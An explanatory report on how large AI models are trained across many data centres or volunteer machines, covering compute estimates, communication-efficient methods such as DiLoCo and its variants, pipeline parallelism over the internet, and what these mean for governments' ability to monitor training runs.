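# Training large AI models across many sites and countries

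## What does it mean to train one model in many places?

Training one AI model in many places means dividing the work of training among machines at several locations, which exchange their results over long-distance links. Until recently, almost nobody trained a large model this way. The companies behind systems such as ChatGPT and Grok used thousands of specialised chips in one building or on one campus, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and long-distance links are slow.

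Electricity is the main reason to look for alternatives to a single site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few sites can supply that much power, so a company may find it easier to build several smaller ones and link them. Start-ups and volunteers, who own no large data centre, have a different motive. They hope to pool many small machines over the internet to train models that no big company controls.

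### What a training run computes

A large language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, usually billions of them, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first phase of training and the one that needs the most communication between chips, the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

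The chips compute the model's predictions for a batch of tokens (the forward pass). They measure the error, then work backwards through the model to find how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly (the backward pass). This list of numbers, one per parameter, is the gradient. The chips then adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. That completes one step, and the run repeats it with the next batch. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 steps, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

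The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from the two passes. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes twice as many, which adds four. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, using machines on several continents. The run took about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. The rule is approximate because it leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, the parameter count should include only those in use.

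### Why the chips have shared a building

No single chip can hold a large model, let alone train it in reasonable time. The parameters of DeepSeek's V3 take up about 2.7 terabytes at 32 bits each, while an Nvidia H100, for some years the standard training chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a German report on an industry benchmark, work that would take a few systems months takes a large cluster days or weeks, if the network between the chips is fast enough.

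The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism. The developer makes several full copies of the model, called replicas, and gives each an equal share of the batch. (A replica may itself occupy many chips.) Each replica computes a gradient from its own share. With K replicas, the system then averages the results,

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

and every replica applies the same average to its parameters. Since the replicas started out identical and made an identical change, they remain identical. Apart from rounding, the outcome is what one enormous machine would have produced from the whole batch. The price of this exactness is that the exchange, known as synchronization, has to happen at every step, and in the plain version of the method no replica can begin the next step until it has the average.

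The exchange is large because a gradient contains as many numbers as the model has parameters. Epoch AI considers training DeepSeek's V3 over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Sending a 32-bit gradient out and receiving the average takes about 8 days, so a run of 235,000 steps would last some 5,000 years. Fitting the same traffic into 100 days would require a link of about 1.2 terabits per second, nearly 20,000 times as fast as the home connection, and the link would never be idle. This calculation is crude, since real systems send fewer bits and overlap the exchange with computation. A household can't buy a link that fast, but the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, probably can. Kryś and colleagues point to analysis suggesting that the unused fibre-optic cable already in the ground across the United States would give them enough capacity.

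That example concerns only bandwidth, the number of bits a link carries per second. Latency is the delay before even a short message arrives. Adding fibre raises bandwidth but does little to reduce latency. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil explains that each connection along a route adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading data, and that light in fibre travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A round trip between two sites 4,000 kilometres apart, roughly the width of the United States, therefore takes at least 40 milliseconds.

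How much a 40-millisecond round trip slows training depends on how often the chips must wait for one. One round trip per step would add less than three hours to a run of 235,000 steps, which is negligible. But developers also split individual layers of a model among chips (tensor parallelism), and those chips must exchange intermediate results many times within each step. At 200 round trips per step, the waiting would total about three weeks. There is therefore good reason to keep chips that share a layer close together, however much fibre a company buys. Data parallelism is the natural candidate for long distances because it has one big exchange per step.

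Communication can slow training even inside one cluster. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), a Russian report on new training software from Nvidia, describes a system that schedules the exchange of parameters separately for each matrix multiplication, so that data moves while the chips compute. On clusters of 256 to 1,024 chips, training ran 1.05 to 1.55 times as fast as with an existing method. These gains came from rescheduling traffic on some of the fastest links available, which suggests how much time chips can lose waiting for data. Over long distances, rescheduling alone isn't enough, so newer methods, of which DiLoCo is the best known, let the replicas diverge for a while instead of synchronizing them at every step.

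### Distributed and decentralized training

A company that links its own campuses can use the same algorithms as a crowd of volunteers who pool their machines, but the two cases are quite different for a regulator. Kryś and colleagues separate them with a grid whose axes are the number of locations that house the chips and the number of parties that contribute them.

| | One location | Many locations |
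|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized: Grok 3 | Distributed: GPT-4.5 |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical, no example | Decentralized: INTELLECT-1 |

Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 on its own chips at one location. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres under its own direction, though the distances between them are not public. INTELLECT-1 used chips from many contributors, connected over the ordinary internet. The remaining combination, which has no example here, would be several parties bringing their chips to one building for a joint run.

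Real training runs do not fit the grid neatly. Kryś and colleagues define a decentralized run as one with no central coordinating entity, but Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1. They concede that no training protocol was fully decentralized when they wrote in 2025. Central control can also take two forms. All synchronization may pass through a single server, or an organisation may assign the work and monitor the machines, and a run may have one form without the other. It makes more sense to treat decentralization as a matter of degree, and to use the word for runs on machines from many independent parties with little central control. A permissionless run, which anyone may join without approval, is far along that scale. Its participants check one another's work cryptographically, and if a machine drops out, the others reorganise and continue.

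Writers use "distributed" and "decentralized" inconsistently. Engineers have long called any run on more than one chip "distributed training", which now describes the training of every large model. Transformer uses "decentralized" for companies that spread a run over their own data centres, and Epoch AI applies the word to both hyperscalers and internet volunteers. The narrower terms are worth keeping because they distinguish who is responsible for a run. A single identifiable company controls a distributed run and could stop it if a court ordered it to, whereas a decentralized run may have hundreds of contributors and may continue if one of them leaves.

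### How large the frontier is

A frontier run is a training run near the largest scale of its time. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the largest known run listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases on AI computing. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 8,000 times as much as INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could deliver about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in training. At that rate, Grok 4 would take 19 days to train and INTELLECT-1 a little over three minutes.

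Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of fourfold to sixfold. The first model it put above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025.

These are outsiders' estimates, because the leading developers no longer publish the numbers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure it labels "speculative" and bases largely on the model's likely size relative to others. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it worked back from remarks that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars and got a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it began to release in September 2026. Without that count, outsiders can't apply the rule of six.

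Companies do mention hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip most developers train on (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*). If fivefold growth has continued since Grok 4, the largest run is now well above 10²⁷ FLOP. That figure is an extrapolation, so 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is best read as a minimum for today's largest run.

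Epoch AI's figures for training compute cover only the final run, not the experiments that precede it. It judged that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in the final run but probably more in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The final run is hard to split across sites, but the experiments are separate and often smaller jobs that a company can run wherever it has spare chips.

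A larger training run does not reliably produce a better model. Evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. Regulators are interested in it partly because it is easier to measure than ability, and some laws now impose requirements on training runs above a certain number of FLOP.

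### Why location matters

A government can inspect a data centre on its territory, tax it, require a licence for it, or cut off its electricity. Frontier data centres are also too large to build in secret, so a government has little trouble finding them. Epoch AI, which has no official powers, tracks them through satellite images and building permits. Its entry for the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, lists about 1.1 gigawatts of power, $35 billion in capital costs, and computing capacity equal to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips (the field's usual unit is the H100-equivalent).

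Kryś and colleagues describe centralized computing as an attractive lever because it is easy to detect and few companies own it. They also worry about losing the option to switch a dangerous system off. Epoch AI observes that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier.

Some specialists think the worry is overdone. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments might regulate AI through its hardware, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity for a frontier run, even counting all their sites together. A government could therefore monitor those companies and their chip purchases, and worry less about individual buildings. This seems right for a large company based in a country that wants to regulate it. Monitoring owners helps less when the sites are in several countries, because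 each government sees only the part in its own country, and less still when the chips belong to many parties.

Whether governments could recognise a distributed run therefore depends largely on how small its sites can be. A 10-gigawatt run divided among ten campuses would still have ten conspicuous sites, each under some government's authority. A thousand 10-megawatt sites scattered over dozens of countries would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary data centres. The question is whether anyone could divide a frontier run into sites so small that no government could recognise one on its own territory.

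## How can sites with slow connections train the same model?

Sites with slow connections can train the same model if they exchange results less often and send fewer bits each time. Each site holds a full copy of the model, as in ordinary data parallelism. It can train that copy alone for many steps and then send one summary of how the parameters have changed, instead of averaging gradients with the other sites at every step.

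### Local SGD

The simplest version of this idea is local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic training step, with each batch of data drawn at random. In local SGD, each replica takes H such steps on its own share of the data, then the replicas average their parameters and continue from the average. H = 1 is the same as ordinary data parallelism, and with H = 100 the replicas communicate a hundredth as often.

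Brendan McMahan and colleagues popularized the approach in 2017 with federated learning, in which phones train a shared model without uploading their owners' data. Phones have slow connections and often drop out, so they can't synchronize frequently.

The replicas drift apart between exchanges, which can make them hard to combine. A neural network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good sets of parameters can be a bad one. Averaging tends to work when the replicas started from the same point and have not moved too far from it. The limit has to be found by experiment, and the early results at scale were discouraging. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 study of image classifiers in which local SGD lost quality with 16 or more replicas.

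### DiLoCo

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is the version that made the idea work for language models. Its inventors at Google DeepMind kept the long stretches of separate training but used better optimizers, the rules that turn a gradient into a change in the parameters. One round goes as follows:

1. Each of the K sites copies the shared parameters, θ, into its own replica.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own data with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and sets the size of the step for each parameter separately. Replica k ends the round with its own parameters, θₖ.
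3. Each site computes its pseudo-gradient, the total change since the round began: Δₖ = θ − θₖ.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K.
5. An outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared parameters, and the next round starts from there.

The pseudo-gradient is the start minus the end, rather than the reverse, because optimizers subtract gradients. If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ, the new θ would be the plain average of the replicas, as in local SGD. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum instead, which also takes account of earlier rounds:

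m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here m is a fading sum of past pseudo-gradients, β sets how slowly it fades, and α is the outer learning rate. The DeepMind team settled on β = 0.9 and α = 0.7. In the first round, m equals Δ, so the shared parameters move by 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 times the average change. If every later round produced the same Δ, m would grow towards 10Δ and the outer step towards 7Δ. The shared model therefore moves faster in directions that persist across rounds, while changes that reverse from one round to the next largely cancel.

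AdamW's running averages never leave the site. The team also tried synchronizing them, which tripled the traffic without a significant gain.

### The 2023 experiment

The main test trained a small model, with 150 million parameters, on C4, a large collection of web text. The team first trained the model normally for 24,000 steps. It then made eight replicas and trained each for 128 rounds of 500 inner steps, or 64,000 steps. To make the test harder, it sorted the text into clusters of similar documents, so that each replica trained on a different kind of text.

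The measure of quality was the model's perplexity on text that was not in its training data. A perplexity of 15 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Computing | Time in steps | Synchronizations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | None | 16.23 |
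| Data parallelism, batch 8 times as large | 8× | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas | 8× | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | None | 14.72 |

With the same amount of computation and the same number of steps, DiLoCo reached a lower perplexity than data parallelism while synchronizing one five-hundredth as often. The last row shows that one replica taking all the steps in sequence did better still with the same amount of computation. Douillard and colleagues explain that combining eight replicas acts like training with too large a batch. DiLoCo uses more chips to finish sooner, but gets somewhat less out of each chip.

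The method tolerated infrequent and unreliable communication. Lengthening the interval between synchronizations from 50 to 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Randomly discarding half of the pseudo-gradients, as might happen over unreliable links, raised it by 2.1%. The number of replicas could also change during the run, because the final quality depended on the total amount of computing and hardly at all on when it was available. However, adding replicas beyond eight brought little improvement, and the largest model in the study had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of leading models at the time.

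### How much bandwidth this saves

If a model has 70 billion parameters and takes 10 seconds to compute each step, a site using ordinary data parallelism with 16-bit numbers sends 2 bytes per parameter, or 140 GB, at every step. To send this within 10 seconds, the site needs a link of 14 gigabytes per second, or 112 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

Now suppose the sites take 100 inner steps between exchanges and send each value of the pseudo-gradient in 4 bits. Each message is 35 GB and the next one follows 1,000 seconds later, so the average rate is 0.28 Gbit/s. This is 400 times less, with a factor of 100 from exchanging less often and a factor of 4 from using fewer bits per value.

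These figures are for traffic in one direction, and each site has to receive about as much as it sends. With more than two sites, traffic also depends on how they compute the average. In a ring all-reduce, a common method, the sites pass partial sums around a circle, and each of the K sites sends 2(K − 1)/K times the size of the message. For eight sites, that raises the two rates to 196 and 0.49 Gbit/s, and the ratio stays at 400.

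The original DiLoCo needs a link faster than its average rate of 0.28 Gbit/s, because it sends all its traffic at the end of each round and the chips sit idle until the transfer finishes. Sending 35 GB over a 1 Gbit/s link takes 280 seconds, so a site that computes for 1,000 seconds each round would lose about 22% of its time. Over a 0.28 Gbit/s link, it would lose half.

### Streaming DiLoCo

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, removed most of that waiting. They divided the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronized the fragments in turn. Each fragment still synchronizes every H steps, but at different steps from the others. If H is 100 and there are two fragments, one synchronizes at steps 100 and 200 and the other at 150 and 250. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so the largest burst of traffic is an eighth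 of what it was.

Training also continues while a fragment is in transit. The site sends its pseudo-gradient for the fragment, takes a few more inner steps, and then blends the updated version with its own:

new fragment = a × local version + (1 − a) × shared version

With a = 0.5, this is a simple average. Waiting up to 10 steps for the update raised the model's error by less than 0.2%. The delay makes latency almost irrelevant, because a round trip across the United States takes 40 milliseconds and a single step lasts several seconds.

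The third change was the 4-bit format used in the example above. One bit holds the sign and three hold an exponent, so a site can send only a few magnitudes, each a power of two. The receiving site adds the values in 32 bits, which keeps rounding errors from building up. The team saw no loss of quality, even in models with a billion parameters.

It then trained a billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with all three changes and 100 inner steps. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes in total, and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11. Both models finished with the same loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. On multiple-choice tests, Streaming DiLoCo scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (54.2% against 53.9%), and lower on a set of school science questions (41.9% against 44.2%). Over a 1 Gbit/s link, the run would take 1,097 hours with data parallelism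 and 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo, compared with 6.75 hours for either method with unlimited bandwidth.

Douillard and colleagues describe this as a step towards a "distributed free lunch". That slightly overstates the result, because their main experiments used two replicas, the easiest case.

In simulations, data parallelism needed about 100 Gbit/s to keep chips busy 95% of the time for a model with 1 billion parameters, and 300 Gbit/s for one with 100 billion. Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s at every size. This is because computation grows faster than communication as models get larger. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ operations, but sending one of them transmits only n² numbers. A bigger model therefore gives each site more time to send its data, so a frontier developer would not necessarily need faster links than a small one.

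### SparseLoCo

A pseudo-gradient has one value for every parameter, and many of those values are tiny, so one way to send less data is to send only the large ones. Douillard and colleagues tried this in Streaming DiLoCo and found that it damaged the model more than rounding did. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, made it work with a method they call SparseLoCo.

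Each site keeps a buffer, eₖ, of changes it has not yet sent. At the end of a round, it adds the new pseudo-gradient to the buffer, sends the largest entries, and subtracts what it sent:

eₖ ← βeₖ + Δₖ

sₖ = Q(Top(eₖ))

eₖ ← eₖ − sₖ

θ ← θ − α(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

"Top" keeps the largest entries within each block of 4,096 and sets the others to zero, and Q rounds the entries that remain to 2 bits. Holding back the remainder for later is called error feedback. Suppose a parameter changes by 0.2 in every round and the site sends only entries above 0.5. With β = 0.95, the buffer holds 0.2 after one round, 0.39 after two and 0.57 after three, when the site sends it. The site therefore eventually sends small changes that persist, but mostly not those that keep reversing direction.

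The formulas contain no outer momentum, and leaving it out turned out to be key. The buffer is already a fading sum of past changes, much like m in DiLoCo. When the researchers kept the outer momentum while sending only the largest values, quality fell sharply. They suspect that the few values sent in each round stayed in the momentum and dominated later updates. Removing the momentum from ordinary DiLoCo also raised the loss, from 2.76 to 2.87. But when each site kept its own momentum and regularly deleted the largest quarter of it, as error feedback does, the loss stayed at 2.76. This is decent evidence that the buffer can replace the momentum.

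If a site sends 128 entries from each block of 4,096, each entry needs 2 bits for its value and, after compression, about 6.6 bits for its position in the block. This averages 0.27 bits per parameter across the model. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the message would shrink from 35 GB to about 2.4 GB.

With eight replicas of a 512-million-parameter model that synchronized every 15 steps, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70. Data parallelism reached 2.69 but sent almost 900 times as much data, and DiLoCo reached 2.76. Synchronizing less often can reduce the savings from sending fewer values each time. At 100 steps, the best loss was 2.82, and each site had to send a quarter of its values instead of 3% to reach it.

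Another limitation is that different sites select different entries. In the live system that Sarfi and colleagues describe, each participant uploads one small message but downloads everybody else's, so incoming traffic grows with the number of participants. The traffic was still manageable for a model with 8 billion parameters, where an exchange over the internet took 12 seconds on average after about four and a half minutes of computing. A later run used the same algorithm to train Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters.

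### Decoupled DiLoCo

All of these methods keep the replicas in lockstep, so if one site is slow or breaks down, the others have to wait for it at the next exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove this dependence. The paper, which Google published in April 2026, reports the most thorough test so far of training across distant data centres by a company that has many of them.

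Their main concern was hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, and one with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In ordinary data parallelism, each failure stops the whole run.

Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner holds a full replica and trains at its own pace. A separate program, the syncer, holds the shared parameters and runs on ordinary processors, which are less likely to fail. The model consists of 24 fragments, and each is due for synchronization once every 24 steps, so one fragment is exchanged at every step. Each exchange works like this:

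1. The learners report how many steps they have taken, and how many tokens they have processed, since they last received the fragment.
2. The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners to report. In most of the experiments, the minimum was one.
3. If there is time to spare before the learners need the result, the syncer waits a little longer so that slower learners can join in. The team calls this the grace window.
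4. The syncer collects the fragment from every learner that has reported, combines the versions, takes the outer step and sends out the result. Each learner overwrites its own copy when the new one arrives.

A learner that misses an exchange isn't counted in it. If it has been away for a long time, it copies the parameters from a healthy learner, which keeps training during the copy.

Since the learners run at different speeds, the syncer gives them different weights:

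weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

A learner that has processed more data gets more weight. If two learners have processed the same number of tokens, the one that took fewer steps gets more weight, because it used larger batches and its gradients were less noisy.

The team also changed the syncer to average the lengths and directions of pseudo-gradients separately for most of the model. Pseudo-gradients from different learners were almost perpendicular, and the average of M perpendicular arrows of equal length is shorter than each arrow by a factor of √M. With 16 learners, plain averaging would therefore shrink the outer step to a quarter. Averaging lengths and directions separately raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 with 16 learners.

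#### Failures

The researchers simulated failures to test the system on hypothetical clusters. They measured "goodput", the share of available chip time spent on useful training. One baseline was "elastic" data parallelism, which drops the failed chips after a short pause and continues with the rest.

| | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 72% | 27% | 18% |
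| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

With eight learners, a failure interrupts only an eighth of the chips, so the system does about as well as an elastic cluster an eighth of the size. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a post on Google DeepMind's website, compares 88% with 27%, but the elastic system's 58% is the fairer comparison because Google already uses elastic training. The advantage is large either way, though it depends on the assumed failure rate, and the real experiments used thousands of chips rather than millions.

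#### Quality

The researchers trained versions of Google's Gemma 4 models with eight learners and compared them with models trained by data parallelism. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven tests with images.

| Parameters | Tokens | Text: data parallelism | Text: decoupled | Images: data parallelism | Images: decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
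| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

Douillard, Rush and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform equally well. That seems right for text. On images, the decoupled models were behind in all three shorter runs, by up to 2.1 points, and caught up only in the two long ones. The long runs are probably more representative of real training, since developers usually train on far more data than the shorter runs used.

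Simulated failures made almost no difference to the scores. With failures at the rate of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, the 5-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images after a trillion tokens. Failures also had little effect on a mixture-of-experts model, which scored 68.4 on text, the same as its data-parallel counterpart without failures.

The team also gave the 5-billion-parameter models light post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The decoupled model scored higher in mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) and lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4). These mixed results don't show a clear advantage for either method.

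#### Mixed and borrowed chips

A company that links its existing sites will probably have different chips at each. The researchers ran four learners on one generation of Google's TPU chips and four on another. The slowest learner was 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers also added random variation in speed.

Goodput was 84% when the syncer waited for all eight learners. It rose to 100% when the syncer went ahead as soon as one had reported, but the model's average score on images fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because most exchanges included only one learner. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100%. The method therefore needs this short wait when learners differ in speed.

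Another experiment simulated a company borrowing idle chips at night. Four learners ran all the time, and up to twelve others joined and left. When the extra learners were available for half of the total computing, training took 62% as long as with four learners alone, as expected if joining and leaving caused no delay. Training with data parallelism took 80% as long.

#### Distance

The team calculated that training a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centres, with one-second steps, would need 198 Gbit/s under data parallelism to keep chips busy 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gbit/s, or 0.84 Gbit/s with 4-bit values. Using 4-bit values raised the loss by 0.09%, but 2-bit values raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo can use 2-bit values because its error feedback returns the rounding error to a buffer that Decoupled DiLoCo doesn't have.

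The team then actually trained a 12-billion-parameter model, using eight learners in four US regions (the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains). According to Douillard, the links between them carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing connections between data centres can provide. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one place. Data parallelism over the same links was more than ten to twenty times slower.

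That last comparison overstates the new method's advantage, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues acknowledge, because a company planning to use data parallelism across the country would reserve much more bandwidth. The comparison with a single location is more informative because it shows that continental distances need not slow a run down. But the results for this run concern speed, and the evidence on quality comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters. All the sites also belonged to Google and took their updates from one syncer, which makes this distributed rather than decentralized training.

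### Gossip methods

Gossip methods avoid both the syncer, which is a single point of control, and the all-reduce, which needs every site to take part. After a series of inner steps, each replica contacts one other replica, often chosen at random, and both move their parameters towards the average of the two. A change made at one site spreads to the others through successive pairings, without any site computing an average for the whole group.

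Averaging the replicas in pairs spreads information among them quickly. If they stopped training and only averaged in random pairs, each round would cut the variance between them by about half. With 16 replicas and carefully chosen partners in each round, four rounds would produce the exact average. In a real run, the replicas keep training, so they never become identical, and the developer has to combine them at the end or pick one.

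Douillard, Rush and colleagues list NoLoCo, a 2025 method that avoids the all-reduce, as a variant of DiLoCo. Gossip appeals to an ordinary company because a slow site delays only its current partner. Gossip could matter more to a government, because a run without a central server has no single machine that the authorities could switch off. Other points of control would remain, because someone still has to distribute the software and the data and decide when to stop.

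### What stays the same

None of these methods reduces the computing a run needs. The rule of six has no term for communication. A site that sends its changes every 100 steps still computes all 100. If the replicas learn a little less from each token than a single model would, the developer needs more computing to reach the same quality.

In the 70-billion-parameter example, a site that processes a million tokens per step would need to perform 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁶ = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP every 10 seconds. That would take roughly 100 H100 chips running at a typical 40% of their rated speed. The site could use fewer chips if it processed fewer tokens, but the developer would then need more sites or more time.

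Memory sets a firmer minimum on the size of each site. AdamW stores two numbers alongside each parameter, so at 32 bits per number, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 840 GB. It takes eleven H100s to hold that much, before the site processes any text. The original DiLoCo raises the total to 1,400 GB because each site also stores the shared parameters and the outer momentum. Streaming DiLoCo can keep nearly all of this extra data in ordinary computer memory and load one fragment at a time onto the GPUs, which must still hold the original 840 GB.

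If every site keeps a full replica of the model, each site needs enough chips to hold it, and a faster internet connection does not change that. An owner whose chips cannot hold the model can join only if the developer divides it among the participants, for example by giving each a few layers, which is known as pipeline parallelism.

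## Can a model be trained when no participant holds all of it?

Participants can train a model that none of them holds in full if each keeps a few of the model's layers and sends its results to whoever holds the next ones. In 2026 Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters this way over the internet. Contributors held only fragments of the model, though Pluralis itself had the whole model.

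Small machines cannot hold a replica of a large model. Training with AdamW at 12 bytes per parameter limits an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, to at most 2 billion parameters. A participant can move AdamW's running averages into ordinary computer memory, but the parameters and gradients of an 8.6-billion-parameter model still take 34 GB at 16 bits each. A single layer is much smaller. Long (2024) pointed out in *Decentralized Training Looms* that one layer of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes about 2 GB at 16 bits.

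### One batch, forward and back

Companies have long used pipeline parallelism, the division of a model by layers, inside data centres. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe Pluralis's system for doing it over the internet. Pluralis divided a 32-layer model into seven consecutive stages. Machines called workers each hold one stage, and several workers hold copies of the same stage. Other machines, called trainers, hold no part of the model and need no GPU. They move the data:

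1. A trainer sends a text of up to 4,096 tokens to a worker in the first stage.
2. The worker runs the text through its layers and returns the activations, which are the intermediate results that the next layer takes as input. In this model, there are 5,120 numbers for each token.
3. The trainer keeps a copy of the activations and forwards them to a worker in the second stage. This continues until the last stage, where a worker computes the prediction error.
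4. The trainer then goes back through the same workers in reverse order. It sends each one its earlier input, along with the gradient of the error with respect to its output.
5. Each worker repeats its forward computation, because it kept nothing from the first time. It computes a gradient for its own parameters, which it stores, and a gradient for its input, which the trainer takes to the stage before.
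6. When the workers in a stage have together processed 2,048 texts, each of them updates its parameters.

A text occupies only one stage at a time, so a single trainer would leave most workers idle. Pluralis needed 745 trainers to keep the workers busy. The trainers send more texts to faster workers and skip workers that have stopped responding, so a slow or broken machine does not delay the rest of its stage.

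Workers with the same layers must also keep their parameters in agreement. Like the replicas in DiLoCo, they update their parameters separately and combine them only occasionally. Every 20 steps, they average a different 5% of their parameters, so that every parameter is averaged within 400 steps. Training continues during the exchange. When the average arrives, each worker adds to its current parameters the difference between the average and the values it sent. Overwriting the parameters with the average would erase the progress made in the meantime.

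Because the copies of a stage differ slightly, the backward pass has to return to the worker that did the forward pass. When Avraham and colleagues had the trainers choose a new worker for the backward pass instead, in a test on a model with a billion parameters, the loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps, which is a large difference.

### The square-cube law

Pipeline parallelism seems badly suited to slow connections, because data must cross every boundary between stages for every text. What makes it feasible is that computing grows faster than this traffic as models get wider. The width, d, is the number of activations per token. A stage with L layers has roughly 12Ld² parameters, so for each token:

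forward computing ≈ 24Ld² operations

data passed on = d numbers

If the model's width doubles, the stage does four times as much computing but sends only twice as much data. With the same chips, a link that could just keep up with the narrower model would then be twice as fast as necessary.

Max Ryabinin and colleagues called this the square-cube law in their 2023 work on SWARM, the system that Agora most resembles. If the width and the number of tokens in a batch both double, computing grows by a factor of eight (two cubed) and data by a factor of four (two squared). According to Long, pipeline methods of this kind had trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200 Mbit/s links at about half the normal speed.

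The law assumes that each participant holds the same number of layers as the model gets wider, which small machines may not be able to do. Doubling the width quadruples the memory each layer needs, so a participant whose memory is already full can hold only a quarter as many layers. Its computing per token then stays the same while the data it sends doubles, which halves the ratio of computing to data sent. Wider models are therefore better suited to training over the internet only if participants have memory to spare.

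Avraham and colleagues point out that a model too large for its participants' memory needs more stages, and each extra stage adds round trips between trainers and workers. Adding trainers can hide the delay, but it also puts more load on the shared directory that the machines use to find one another.

### Compressing the activations

Pluralis could not rely on the square-cube law alone and had to shrink the activations by a factor of about 100. At 32 bits per number, the activations for one text come to 4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits, or 671 megabits. Sending them over a 200 Mbit/s link takes 3.4 seconds, whereas a typical worker in the middle stages computed for less than 0.3 seconds at a time.

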